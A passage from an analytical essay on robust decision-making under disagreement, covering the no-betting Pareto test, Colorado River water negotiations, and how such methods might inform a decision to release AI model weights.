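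*How to build a campfire?* (2026) objects to writing principles of justice into a model's logic because this understates how uncertain people are about justice itself. It proposes that modellers work with stakeholders throughout and ask what a given result would imply for a particular question of justice. The two approaches can support each other. JUSTICE can show that an ethical choice has large consequences, but people still have to decide whether "priority to the worse-off" fairly describes what they want.

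### Agreement for opposite reasons

Conflicting beliefs can also make people agree when they shouldn't. Suppose two AI companies can keep a truce worth 0.6 to each, or race for a prize worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each company thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so each expects 0.8 from racing and prefers it to the truce. They agree on racing, but they can't both be right about their chances of winning, because those chances can't add up to 1.6.

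No shared estimate would make both companies prefer to race. If *p* is the first company's chance of winning, that company gains from racing only when *p* is above 0.6. The second company gains only when 1 − *p* is above 0.6, that is, when *p* is below 0.4. But if the truce were worth only 0.45 to each company, both could prefer to race while agreeing that their chances were equal.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, gave the problem its name. Mongin argued that society must respect a unanimous preference, as the Pareto principle demands, only when people also share their reasons for it. His objection applies even if each company in the race reasoned correctly from its own estimates. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler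 used the example of two men who agree to a duel because each expects to win.

This challenges "agree on decisions", the approach in which parties adopt the same plan for different reasons. Suppose the access and caution groups set aside the possibility of a rival's release and negotiate a trigger deal. Under the deal, the developer keeps the model in-house for a short trial while independent testers compare attacks with defences. The developer then publishes the weights if defences keep up with attacks, and withholds the model permanently if they don't. The table compares the deal's final outcomes with the funded package.

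| Group | Plan | Misuse outpaces defence | Defence keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Trigger deal | 10 | 95 |
| Access | Safeguarded release with funded defences | 68 | 78 |
| Caution | Trigger deal | 90 | 30 |
| Caution | Safeguarded release with funded defences | 50 | 70 |

If the access group is 90% sure that defence will keep pace, it expects 86.5 from the trigger deal and 77 from the package. If the caution group is 90% sure that misuse will pull ahead, it expects 84 from the deal and 52 from the package. Both groups therefore sign the deal, but only because their forecasts differ. The access group should prefer the deal only if the chance that defence keeps pace is above 77%, and the caution group only if that chance is below 50%. Each group has bet the release of the model on its own forecast, and one of them will be much worse off than under the package.

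### A test for hidden bets

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a way to screen out such agreements without rejecting every deal between people who disagree. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is at least one set of probabilities that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it, even if none of them actually holds it.

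One of their examples shows why the second condition doesn't require agreement. Agnes has an idea for a company that would net $10 million if it succeeded and lose a $1 million investment if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30%, but he offers the $1 million in return for half the profit, which by his estimate gives him an expected gain of $0.8 million. The deal passes the test because both would also want it if they shared Agnes's estimate. It moves the risk to someone willing to bear it and doesn't depend on their disagreement about the odds.

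Gilboa and colleagues also prove that an analyst can check the second condition without knowing what anybody believes. A change meets the second condition if, for every set of weights the analyst could give the groups, their weighted total rises in at least one future. If any set of weights makes the total fall in every future, the change is a bet. Equal weights show that the trigger deal is a bet, because its total is 100 against the package's 118 when misuse outpaces defence, and 125 against 148 when defence keeps pace. A move from restricted release to the package meets the second condition, because both groups would prefer it if they were certain that a rival would release an equal model.

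Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's 2004 paper had proposed a stricter repair. Society must respect unanimous preferences only where people hold the same beliefs about the relevant options. Under that condition, society must average people's utilities and, separately, their probabilities. In the race, the companies put the first one's chance of winning at 0.8 and 0.2, which average to 0.5. Each company could then expect only 0.5 from racing, so a planner using these averages would keep the truce that both companies wanted to break. Gilboa and colleagues think averaging suits decisions that somebody must make for everyone at once, such as whether to wage war. Whether to publish a powerful model's weights is arguably another such decision.

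Critics disagree about how strict the no-betting test should be. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong require the shared probabilities to lie within the range of the parties' own beliefs. Otherwise, a belief that everybody rejects could justify a deal. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if each party might be wrong, all of them might be. Gabrielle Gayer suggests a stricter test, in which a change must benefit each person under everybody's beliefs. People who regard probabilities as nothing more than a mathematical summary of someone's choices have a more basic objection. They see no reason to treat a difference in beliefs differently from a difference in tastes.

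Gilboa and Samuelson, two of the test's inventors, make the criticism most relevant to a release decision. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, they argue that the definition may be too narrow when people are not Bayesian, meaning that they don't hold definite probabilities which they update on evidence. People are normally in this position under deep uncertainty. A group without definite probabilities may want a deal because it protects the group across a wide range of futures, which is a better reason than confidence in winning a bet. The test therefore works best as a warning. If a deal fails it, the parties should ask each other, before they sign, what they expect to happen.

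Mongin's distinction between preferring something and deciding on it also limits what the test can show. A unanimous decision may be legitimate because the people affected made it, even if their unanimity doesn't show that the result is good. This defence is weaker for the companies in the race, because the result would also affect other people.

### Opposed forecasts and shared recommendations

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. "AI 2027" forecast that AI would radically transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. In "AI as Normal Technology", Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expected AI to spread gradually, more like electricity or the internet. Their newsletter of the same name later discussed why a "middle ground" between the two accounts is hard to find.

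After a workshop in July 2025, both sides nevertheless accepted 11 points, which Eli, Thomas and colleagues set out in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Five are about how AI will develop and six are about risks and policy. Both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They agreed that governments need the expertise to follow the industry, and that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They also agreed that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, but disagreed about whether it was likely.

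This agreement doesn't look like a hidden bet, because each side could adopt the other's forecast and keep the recommendation. An audit could reveal an approaching surge in capabilities if the first group is right, and it would help people manage ordinary failures if the second is right. The agreement therefore passes even Gayer's tougher version of the test. Eli and colleagues make much the same argument for openness about AI development, which they think is useful even if AI never speeds up its own improvement.

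The forecasts matter more for other decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan think that other ways of controlling AI can help manage its effects even if alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, remains unsolved. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists this among six objections to Kapoor and Narayanan's position. Some of the other objections are also about facts, such as how quickly advanced AI will spread. But another is to giving "speculative" risks low priority, and that dispute may also involve values, because people who agree on the odds of a disaster may still differ over how much to sacrifice to prevent it.

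The two sides may have found common ground partly because they wanted similar things. Both hoped for the benefits of AI and feared a catastrophe. Their success shows that people can find common ground without first resolving a factual dispute, but it is weak evidence about groups whose aims conflict, such as the access and caution groups.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts positions on AI by two questions that look mainly factual: how transformative AI could be, and how far slow-changing people and organisations will limit its effects. Its authors take both the potential and the limits seriously. They object to the view, which they call technological determinism, that superintelligence will overcome these limits, and observe that many AI chief executives share it with some of the industry's strongest critics. The executives want to build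 the technology, and the critics want to slow it down. Since the two camps agree on how powerful superintelligence would be, they must disagree about something else, perhaps whether anyone could control it or whether its benefits are worth the risk.

The opposite corner of their chart represents people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but they criticise those who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. Evidence that AI-designed drugs work might persuade somebody who only doubts that clinical trials could safely go faster, but it won't persuade somebody who values the present system for its own sake.

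Kapoor and colleagues also want better evidence on whether AI can automate AI research. They think tests with easily checked answers are misleading, so they plan to run regular trials on long, open-ended projects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. Repeating such trials with newer models could narrow the factual dispute between the two camps. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This matters for the release decision because a caution group that agreed would have more reason to accept the funded package. Kapoor and colleagues also want more investment in society's resilience.

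### What agreement on the facts would leave

Some disputes would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Suppose everyone agreed that AI systems would eventually replace humanity, that these successors would be conscious and live well, and that the last humans would die peacefully after long lives. Some people would welcome this future because it contains so much worthwhile life. Others would see it as a terrible loss because they care about human beings and the continuation of human culture, which they think no number of happy successors could replace.

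Real arguments about successors also involve facts, and the swap test can identify those facts. Some people who welcome AI successors would change their minds if they learned that the systems felt nothing. For them, the question to investigate is whether the systems are conscious. Someone who thinks humanity should continue regardless of what the machines feel has no reason to wait for the answer.

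But researchers may never find a test for machine consciousness that both sides accept, and other evidence may arrive too late. The companies in the race will learn who was overconfident only when one of them wins. A developer that releases a model openly may learn that misuse has outpaced defence when it can no longer withdraw the model. In such cases, the parties need a compromise or a rule even though their dispute is about facts.

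## Do these methods bring opposed parties to agreement?

The United States government recently used robust planning methods in a dispute among the seven states that share the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. The states' rules for handling water shortages were due to expire in 2026, and they badly needed a compromise.

The dispute goes back to the Colorado River Compact of 1922, which divided the river between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). The Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026) explains that each basin may use 7.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The Upper Basin must also let at least 75 million acre-feet flow downstream over any ten years, and a 1944 treaty promises Mexico 1.5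 million a year. These commitments total 16.5 million acre-feet a year, but the river's natural flow averaged about 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. Water users have covered the gap by drawing down the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell upstream and Lake Mead downstream.

### A public tool for exploring the river

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, wanted everyone with a stake in the river to be able to test new rules themselves. With the University of Colorado and Virga Labs, a private company, it built a website where users can design a strategy for operating the two reservoirs and run it through the agency's long-term model. Joseph Kasprzyk, lead author of the paper that introduced MORDM, co-wrote a conference abstract about the site. The abstract appears in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool to be presented at WaterSciCon24*.

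A user first chooses one approach to releasing water from Lake Powell and another to cutting deliveries to the Lower Basin. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* lists up to 48 combinations. Smith and Bonham (2025), in *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool*, count 56, from seven release approaches and eight delivery approaches. Each combination has dozens of settings. The tool can compare hundreds of strategies in more than 8,000 futures, which combine different river flows, demands for water and starting conditions.

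Users choose among more than 100 measures of performance and many definitions of robustness. Someone worried about electricity might want Lake Powell to stay above 3,490 feet, because Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power below that level. Someone worried about farms might want a limit on water cuts. To find a strategy's vulnerability, the user looks for conditions, such as a long run of dry years, that would make it fail the chosen standard.

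The developers stocked the site with strategies in advance. They found them by running 40 optimisation problems at once with Borg, the search algorithm from the Lower Rio Grande Valley study. These strategies showed newcomers which trade-offs were possible and gave "cover" to people who added their own. Every strategy on the site is anonymous, and the Bureau of Reclamation promised that not even its own staff could link one to a user. A state's negotiators could therefore test a concession without revealing to their opponents that they were considering it.

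But the tool left out some of what the states were arguing about. According to Smith and Bonham, it did not model how water users would divide a shortage, what they might conserve voluntarily, or how other reservoirs would operate. Its built-in options changed releases from Lake Powell and deliveries to the Lower Basin, but included no direct way to impose cuts on the Upper Basin. The agency offered to model other ideas on request.

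### From the tool to the official alternatives

Before changing the rules, the agency had to publish an environmental impact statement comparing several alternatives. Smith and Bonham report that conservation groups, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used the tool to develop their formal input. They do not name any state among these users, although the University of Colorado Boulder says more generally that the negotiations drew on the tool.

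The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), which announced the final choice, describes where each alternative came from. The table also gives the largest yearly cut each would make to Lower Basin deliveries, including an assumed share for Mexico.

| Alternative | Main origin | Largest cut (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Legal baseline for comparison | 0.6 |
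| Basic coordination | Designed to work without new agreements | 1.48 |
| Supply driven | Ideas the agency explored with the states in 2025 | 2.1 |
| Enhanced coordination | Ideas from tribes, federal agencies and others | 3.0 |
| Preferred | Framework the agency developed in spring 2026 | 3.6 |
| Maximum operational flexibility | Proposal from conservation groups | 4.0 |

The tool probably helped to shape one of the alternatives, since conservation groups used the tool and that alternative drew on a proposal from such groups. The analysts who wrote the impact statement also used methods for deep uncertainty, testing the alternatives against several sets of possible river flows instead of one forecast. The public could then respond to a draft, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* records 18,127 submissions, more than 17,000 of which were form letters.

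### What the two basins wanted

The states' own negotiations went badly. In March 2024, the two basins submitted rival plans, which the Congressional Research Service compares.

| Issue | Lower Basin's plan | Upper Basin's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in most dry conditions | 1.25 million acre-feet a year from the Lower Basin states | 1.5 million from the Lower Basin |
| Cuts in the driest conditions | Up to 3.9 million in total, with the last 2.4 million split equally between the Upper Basin and the Lower Basin plus Mexico | Up to 3.0 million, all from the Lower Basin |
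| What triggers the cuts | Storage across the whole river system | Storage in Lakes Powell and Mead |
| What determines releases from Lake Powell | Storage across the system and recent water use in the Upper Basin | Storage in Lake Powell alone |

The two basins' proposals were closer on some numbers than their political dispute would suggest. For the driest conditions, the Lower Basin offered cuts of up to 2.7 million acre-feet from itself and Mexico, while the Upper Basin asked the Lower Basin for up to 3.0 million. They differed more over the Upper Basin's own cuts, which would reach 1.2 million acre-feet under the Lower Basin's plan and stay at zero under the Upper Basin's.

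The seven states are less opposed to each other than the access and caution groups are. They all want the dams to keep working and Lake Powell to stay high enough to release water reliably. But an acre-foot of water that a farm in Colorado consumes can't also reach Phoenix. Drexler's argument for cooperation relied on a growing supply of resources, whereas these states had to share a loss.

### The decision and the lawsuits

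By June 2026 the talks were deadlocked. Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* that the agency had announced it would impose a ten-year plan if the states could not agree. The Secretary of the Interior convened all seven governors several times, which his department describes as a first in modern history. They still reached no consensus, and he adopted the federal plan on August 21.

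The plan is a framework of broad limits for 2027 to 2036. The department expects to issue detailed operating guidelines every two years, and can add to them anything the states agree on in the meantime. Under the framework, the three Lower Basin states could lose up to 3.0 million acre-feet a year combined (the 3.6 million in the table of alternatives includes Mexico). Three years earlier, the department and the states had set out to write detailed rules that would last 20 years. Snider (2026), in *The West's moment of reckoning is here on the Colorado River*, called the result "a kick-the-can exercise".

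Some of the parties did agree on a smaller deal. The cuts for 2027 and 2028 follow a proposal from the Lower Basin states. Arizona gives up 760,000 acre-feet a year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. Mexico accepted a further 250,000 in a separate agreement with the United States. The plan also assumes that the Upper Basin states will save 200,000 acre-feet a year, but it doesn't require them to.

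Nevada sued three days after the decision. The state loses 17% of its allocation in the first two years, according to WRRC's *Nevada Sues Over New Colorado River Plan’s ‘Devasting’ Cuts* (2026). Inside Climate News' *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds* reports that its 300,000 acre-feet could later shrink to 86,500. Nevada argues, among other things, that the department failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives, even though a public tool was available for comparing hundreds of strategies.

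The dispute has since widened. Wyoming's governor promised to "vigorously fight" any unlawful reductions in his state's water (Cowboy State Daily, *Shots Fired*, 2026). Arizona, which faces the deepest near-term cuts, moved to join Nevada's case on October 16 (Heath, *Drawing a line in the sand*, 2026). On November 6, Klepp reported that federal lawyers had asked for an extension (*Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026).

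### Why the states did not agree

One explanation is that the states were arguing about their legal rights, which a reservoir model can't settle. Arizona has long considered a "compact call", a legal demand that the Upper Basin send more water downstream. KUER's *Nevada sues over Colorado River cuts. Arizona is weighing its options* (2026) reports that Arizona's legislature has built up a $9 million fund for Colorado River litigation. The demand is becoming more plausible as the river shrinks. In 2026, the federal government reduced the yearly release from Lake Powell to 6 million acre-feet. Ten years at that rate would deliver 60 million, short of the compact's 75 million.

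A party that expects to win in court has less reason to settle. Suppose the basins are fighting over the 1.2 million acre-feet that the Lower Basin wants the Upper Basin to give up in the driest years. The Lower Basin thinks it has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and the Upper Basin thinks it has a 60% chance of keeping all of it. The Lower Basin then expects to gain 840,000 acre-feet in court, while the Upper Basin expects to lose only 480,000. No settlement will satisfy both unless avoiding the cost, delay and risk of a trial is worth at least 360,000 acre-feet to them combined.

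Those odds are invented, but KUER reports that some of the real negotiators described taking the river's future to the Supreme Court as "rolling the dice" and "a folly". Nevada's suit may not settle the main dispute, since it mostly concerns the procedures the department followed. Elizabeth Koebele, a water policy researcher at the University of Nevada, Reno, doubts that the suit will bring the big questions about the river before the Supreme Court.

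The Upper Basin, at least, may have found waiting for the federal decision more attractive. The Secretary of the Interior can divide shortages among the Lower Basin states, but the Congressional Research Service notes that he has no similar authority upstream. The Upper Basin could therefore expect an imposed plan to spare it from mandatory cuts, and the adopted plan did. As in the release example, the default gave one side little reason to make concessions. Waiting still carried risks for the Upper Basin. In 2026 the government planned to move up to 1 million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, an Upper Basin reservoir, to keep Lake Powell from falling too low, and a court could rule against the upstream states.

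The drought also made every concession more painful. The winter of 2025–26 brought the lowest snowpack on record, and by August the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. Snider points out that managers had spent two decades drawing down these reserves to cover the gap between supply and demand, so little stored water was left to make a deal easier.

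Scarcity alone doesn't explain the failure, though, because the states had made drought agreements in 2007 and 2019. In 2023, the Lower Basin states agreed to save another 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, and the federal government offered to pay for 2.3 million of them. That deal closely resembled the release package with funded defences. It was also easier to arrange than a 20-year settlement because it involved three states and lasted only a few years.

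The web tool's limits may have mattered too, since a model that doesn't show who bears a shortage can't help much with a dispute over who should bear it. But the seven states still did not settle even though the official impact statement went further than the tool. For one alternative, the statement compared two ways of dividing cuts within the Lower Basin, one giving priority to older water rights and the other combining state shares with proportional cuts.

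Each party's fallback seems to explain the pattern best. The three Lower Basin states all expected imposed cuts, and they reached a two-year deal with each other. The Upper Basin states expected no such cuts and did not accept any. Still, a two-year deal among three neighbours might be easier to reach than a 20-year deal among seven states, whatever the fallback.

### What a single river cannot show

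Nobody knows whether the web tool narrowed the dispute or made no difference. The states agreed on new rules in 2007, before the tool existed, but they had much more water in storage then. Agencies may also use elaborate methods mainly when a dispute is already difficult, which would make the methods look less effective than they are.

Louisiana is a more encouraging example. The state lost nearly 1,900 square miles of coastal land between 1932 and 2010. For the state's 2012 coastal master plan, RAND researchers built a tool that compared hundreds of possible projects, including levees and restored marshes, under different assumptions about the future coast. Officials and stakeholders could see how different priorities would change the list of projects. The state chose 109 projects costing about $50 billion over 50 years, and the legislature approved the plan unanimously.

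Louisiana's parties were much less opposed than the Colorado River states. Nearly everyone on the coast wanted more land and less flooding, and the planners were deciding how to spend money, not whose water supply to cut. Projects for different parishes might compete with each other, but a list of 109 projects could serve many interests.

The sharpest conflict was over sediment diversions, which send muddy river water into the marshes to build new land. Many fishers and oyster growers opposed them because the fresh water would damage their catch. Construction of the largest, the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, began in 2023 at an expected cost of about $3 billion, but the state cancelled the project in 2025 after rising costs and local opposition. A plan can win a unanimous vote as a package, and the parts that impose a heavy loss on one group can still fail.

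### Will the parties keep to a compromise?

The four North Carolina water utilities described earlier have better reasons to cooperate, since they can transfer water to one another during a drought. In *Beyond optimality* (2014), Jonathan Herman and colleagues used MORDM to search for regional plans that would suit all four. Plans that performed best under expected conditions often did much worse when those conditions changed modestly, and this could hurt some of the four cities more than others.

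The most important factor was how fast demand for water grew. Slowing the region's growth in demand from about 3% a year to 2.4% would make the utilities substantially more robust and reduce the tension between them. But this requires cooperation, because each utility benefits when its neighbours save water and may be tempted to leave most of the saving to them.

David Gold and colleagues examined that temptation in *Power and Pathways* (2022), a later study of water utilities in the same region. They start from a regional compromise and let one utility search for a better plan for itself while the others keep to the agreement. This shows whether that utility would gain by deviating and how much its partners would suffer. The test is a useful addition to a robustness analysis, because a plan that holds up in thousands of droughts may still fail if one partner does better by leaving it.

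The same test gives different results for two of the compromises in the AI example. Suppose the developer shares the access group's preferences and has agreed to start with safeguarded release, then restrict access if misuse outpaces defence. If that happens, keeping the promise gives the access group 45 points and breaking it gives them 70. The caution group gets 65 at best if the developer keeps the promise and 30 if it doesn't. The developer is therefore most tempted to break the agreement when misuse outpaces defence, which is the outcome the caution group wanted protection against.

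The package with funded defences is easier to sustain. If the developer releases the model and then stops paying for the defences, the access group gains only 2 points in any future, while the caution group loses 10 to 20. A penalty worth slightly more than 2 points to the developer would keep it paying, whereas the conditional plan would need a penalty worth more than 25. A group choosing between these compromises should therefore consider what each side would gain by breaking them, as well as the promised results.

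### Do the tools change people's decisions?

Experiments can isolate the effect of a planning tool, which records of real negotiations can't do. In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. Some used a tool that presented the future as a set of scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts.

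The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the full range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The result is good evidence that how a tool presents uncertainty can change what people choose.

But the participants were not bargaining with anyone who wanted the fishery to fail, and two sides that each make a more robust choice may still choose different options. In the release example, the access group's score for open release never falls below 85, and the caution group's score for holding back never falls below 65. No other option has a better worst case for either group. A tool that drew their attention to the worst futures would therefore give each group another reason to keep its favourite.

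## Could a lab or a government use this for an AI release?

Nobody seems to have run a full many-objective analysis of a real AI release. In 2023, one advocate proposed an agent-based model of AI governance, a simulation in which companies, regulators and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would search it for good policies, as they do with lake and river models. The advocate knew of no one who had tried this. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) presents only a design for a similar regulatory laboratory, intended to find policies that undermine each other and rules that increase the harm they target.

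The closest thing to an application concerns emergencies, not releases. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the principles of RDM to work out what a government should be able to do in an AI crisis. It covers four kinds of threat: loss of control over an AI system, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and collected scenarios for all eight combinations. This guards against a list dominated by one kind of scenario. American emergency planners once used a set of 15 scenarios in which 12 concerned terrorism, and this skewed the resulting priorities towards it.

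The researchers then rated government capabilities in every scenario and counted the scenarios in which each one passed. They compared five rules for passing, one of which required a capability to apply, work at least moderately well and avoid the worst side effects. Under most of the rules, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries passed most often. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%.

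The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. The pilot also leaves out the conflict between the access and caution groups. Its five rules represent different attitudes that one government might take to risk, so agreement among them doesn't settle what to do when two groups want opposite results.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, do search for packages of AI policies, with the same kind of evolutionary algorithm that MORDM uses. But they merge the objectives first:

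score = α × harm reduced − β × cost + γ × public support

Members of the public rated their support for each action, and the research team rated the costs. A language model that the team had matched to public ratings estimated how much each action would reduce the severity and spread of a harm. For political manipulation with generative AI, there were 31 possible actions, which can be combined into just over two billion packages. Across the three harms in the study, the search recommended only one or two actions when the criteria had equal weights, and between 7 and 15 when only harm counted. The larger packages often included actions that the team considered legally or technically impossible.

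Barnett and colleagues have users set weights first because, they argue, this forces users to be open about trade-offs, whereas someone who picks from a Pareto set afterwards can keep their reasons private. This is a good reply to the objection that weights hide values, provided the user publishes the weights. But the team acknowledges that a merged score can also hide options. In the worked example, no weighting selects restricted release once the funded package is available, so a caution group that preferred restricted release would never see it in the results.

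RAND's recent work on AI strategy relies more on the reasoning behind robustness than on the calculations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends investments that would be useful no matter when advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six broad national strategies and ends with "no-regret" steps. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) gives priority to avoiding disaster, whatever course the technology takes.

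These are plans for one country. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience to AI accidents, which would support the funded package. He says his scenarios do not consider whether one part of the population gets the benefits and another the harms, which is a large part of the dispute between opposed groups. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) address polarised debate. They look for what humanity needs to enjoy AI's benefits, including enough stability among rivals, but people who want superintelligence never to exist may not share that aim.

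### Thresholds that companies already use

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes similar thresholds, under different names, in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must add stronger safeguards or withhold the model. Such a threshold resembles a minimum for the caution group, except that the company that wants to release the model sets it.

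Mengesha reports that Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. Marginal risk partly supports this, because holding a model back prevents less harm once a rival has released an equal one. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

The policies contain other parts of an adaptive plan. According to Mengesha, they set out who decides, require documents such as reports on a model's abilities, and commit the companies to halting or withholding deployment if the required safeguards are missing. The companies also monitor their models after release.

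But each trigger covers one kind of hazard and applies only within one company. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger for a danger that crosses categories, such as a cyberattack that compromises safety procedures in a biology laboratory. The companies also set the thresholds themselves. A hospital that feared an attack, or a campaigner who wanted more time for defenders to prepare, could object to a release but could not veto it.

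Even a skilled outsider may struggle to verify that a model is below a danger threshold. Mengesha and colleagues report that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Sarma and colleagues point out that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report for their own models. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may therefore mean only that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do.

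A clean test result may not reassure the caution group. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tests catch 60% of models that exceed it and wrongly flag 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 such models, 80 pass, and 8 of those are over the threshold. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the model exceeds the threshold only from 20% to 10%.

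### Where an AI release differs from a reservoir

Water planners can check a reservoir model against decades of recorded flows, but there are no such records for checking a model of what follows from releasing an AI system more capable than any before it. Sarma and colleagues find that even forecasts of when such systems will arrive have no track record, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. Human judgement is an unreliable substitute. When Barnett and colleagues had six or seven members of the public rate each of 234 scenarios of AI harm, the raters' agreement averaged only 0.07, where 1 is complete agreement.

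RDM tolerates a poor model better than forecasting does, because an analyst can check how wrong the scores must be before the decision changes. With both groups' thresholds at 40, restricted release and the funded package each pass in all three futures. But restricted release gives the access group exactly 40 if a rival releases an equal model, so it would fail if that score were one point too high. The package fails only if one of its scores is more than 10 points too high.

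That check can't reveal futures that nobody listed. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests a low-effort way to find some of them. The analyst tries to write a plausible, concrete story in which the proposal makes the world better, and looks for where the story runs into difficulty.

Rivals cause a different problem because they may respond to a release, whereas a drought doesn't respond to a water utility's plans. The worked example assumes that the developer's choice doesn't affect whether the rival releases its model. Leaving aside the future where misuse outpaces defence, suppose the rival has a 60% chance of releasing under either option. The caution group then expects 66 points from restricted release and about 65 from the package. But if the package provokes the rival, so that the chance is 60% with the package and 10% with restricted release, the group expects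 73.5 from restricted release and still about 65 from the package. Its expected loss from choosing the package over restricted release grows from less than 1 point to more than 8.

Some evidence suggests that competitors respond to each other in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices about safety depended on their position in the race and on their opponents' behaviour, though the findings come from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of countries racing to build superintelligence, in which a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when neither side is sure the technology can be built.

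Analysts can account for rivals' reactions by defining each future by the kind of rival it contains, then simulating what that rival does. The rival might copy the developer in one future and release regardless of what the developer does in another. The assumptions about rivals may be wrong, but analysts can vary them as they vary rainfall. Publishing the results may still change the race, because optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

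A developer can't recall published model weights, whereas a water agency can revise most of its operating rules. Robust methods can account for this by comparing plans that unfold in stages. Among the original options, with equal weights and equally likely futures, safeguarded release scored 60.8, restricted release 55.8 and open release 54.2. A developer could instead start with restricted release and widen it to safeguarded release unless misuse outpaces defence. This plan would score 62.5 if the developer immediately learned which future it was in. Starting with open release would still score 54.2, because the developer couldn't reverse the release after learning more.

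However, delay lowers the staged plan's score. If the model is useful for twelve months and the restricted stage lasts three, the score falls to 60.8, the same as for immediate safeguarded release. On these numbers, waiting is better only if the developer can find out what it needs in less than three months. A group that fears permanent damage would reasonably accept a longer wait, because averaging over twelve months treats an attack as ending when the model is withdrawn.

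Three months is also very little time for the kind of deliberation that water and landslide planners have used, which took three years in the Italian town. In a crisis there may be only hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that nobody controlled, and they wished that the government had prepared a plan.

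People's time limits the speed of this work more than computing does. One of Barnett and colleagues' searches took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180, while Mengesha and colleagues rated only a fifth of the capabilities in their study because they lacked the working hours. The slow work should therefore happen before there is a model to release. Groups can name the futures they worry about and record what they could accept for a whole class of models, so that analysts only have to update the scores when a particular model is ready. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators be able to act early and adjust quickly as conditions change.

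Some people affected by a release will have no part in this process. Suppose the developer's funded defences don't reach hospitals in poorer countries, so people there give the package the same scores the caution group gives plain safeguarded release (30, 60 and 50). If they also need a score of at least 40, the package passes in two futures instead of three. If they share the caution group's scores for restricted release, that option still passes in all three. Including them would therefore break the tie in favour of restricted release.

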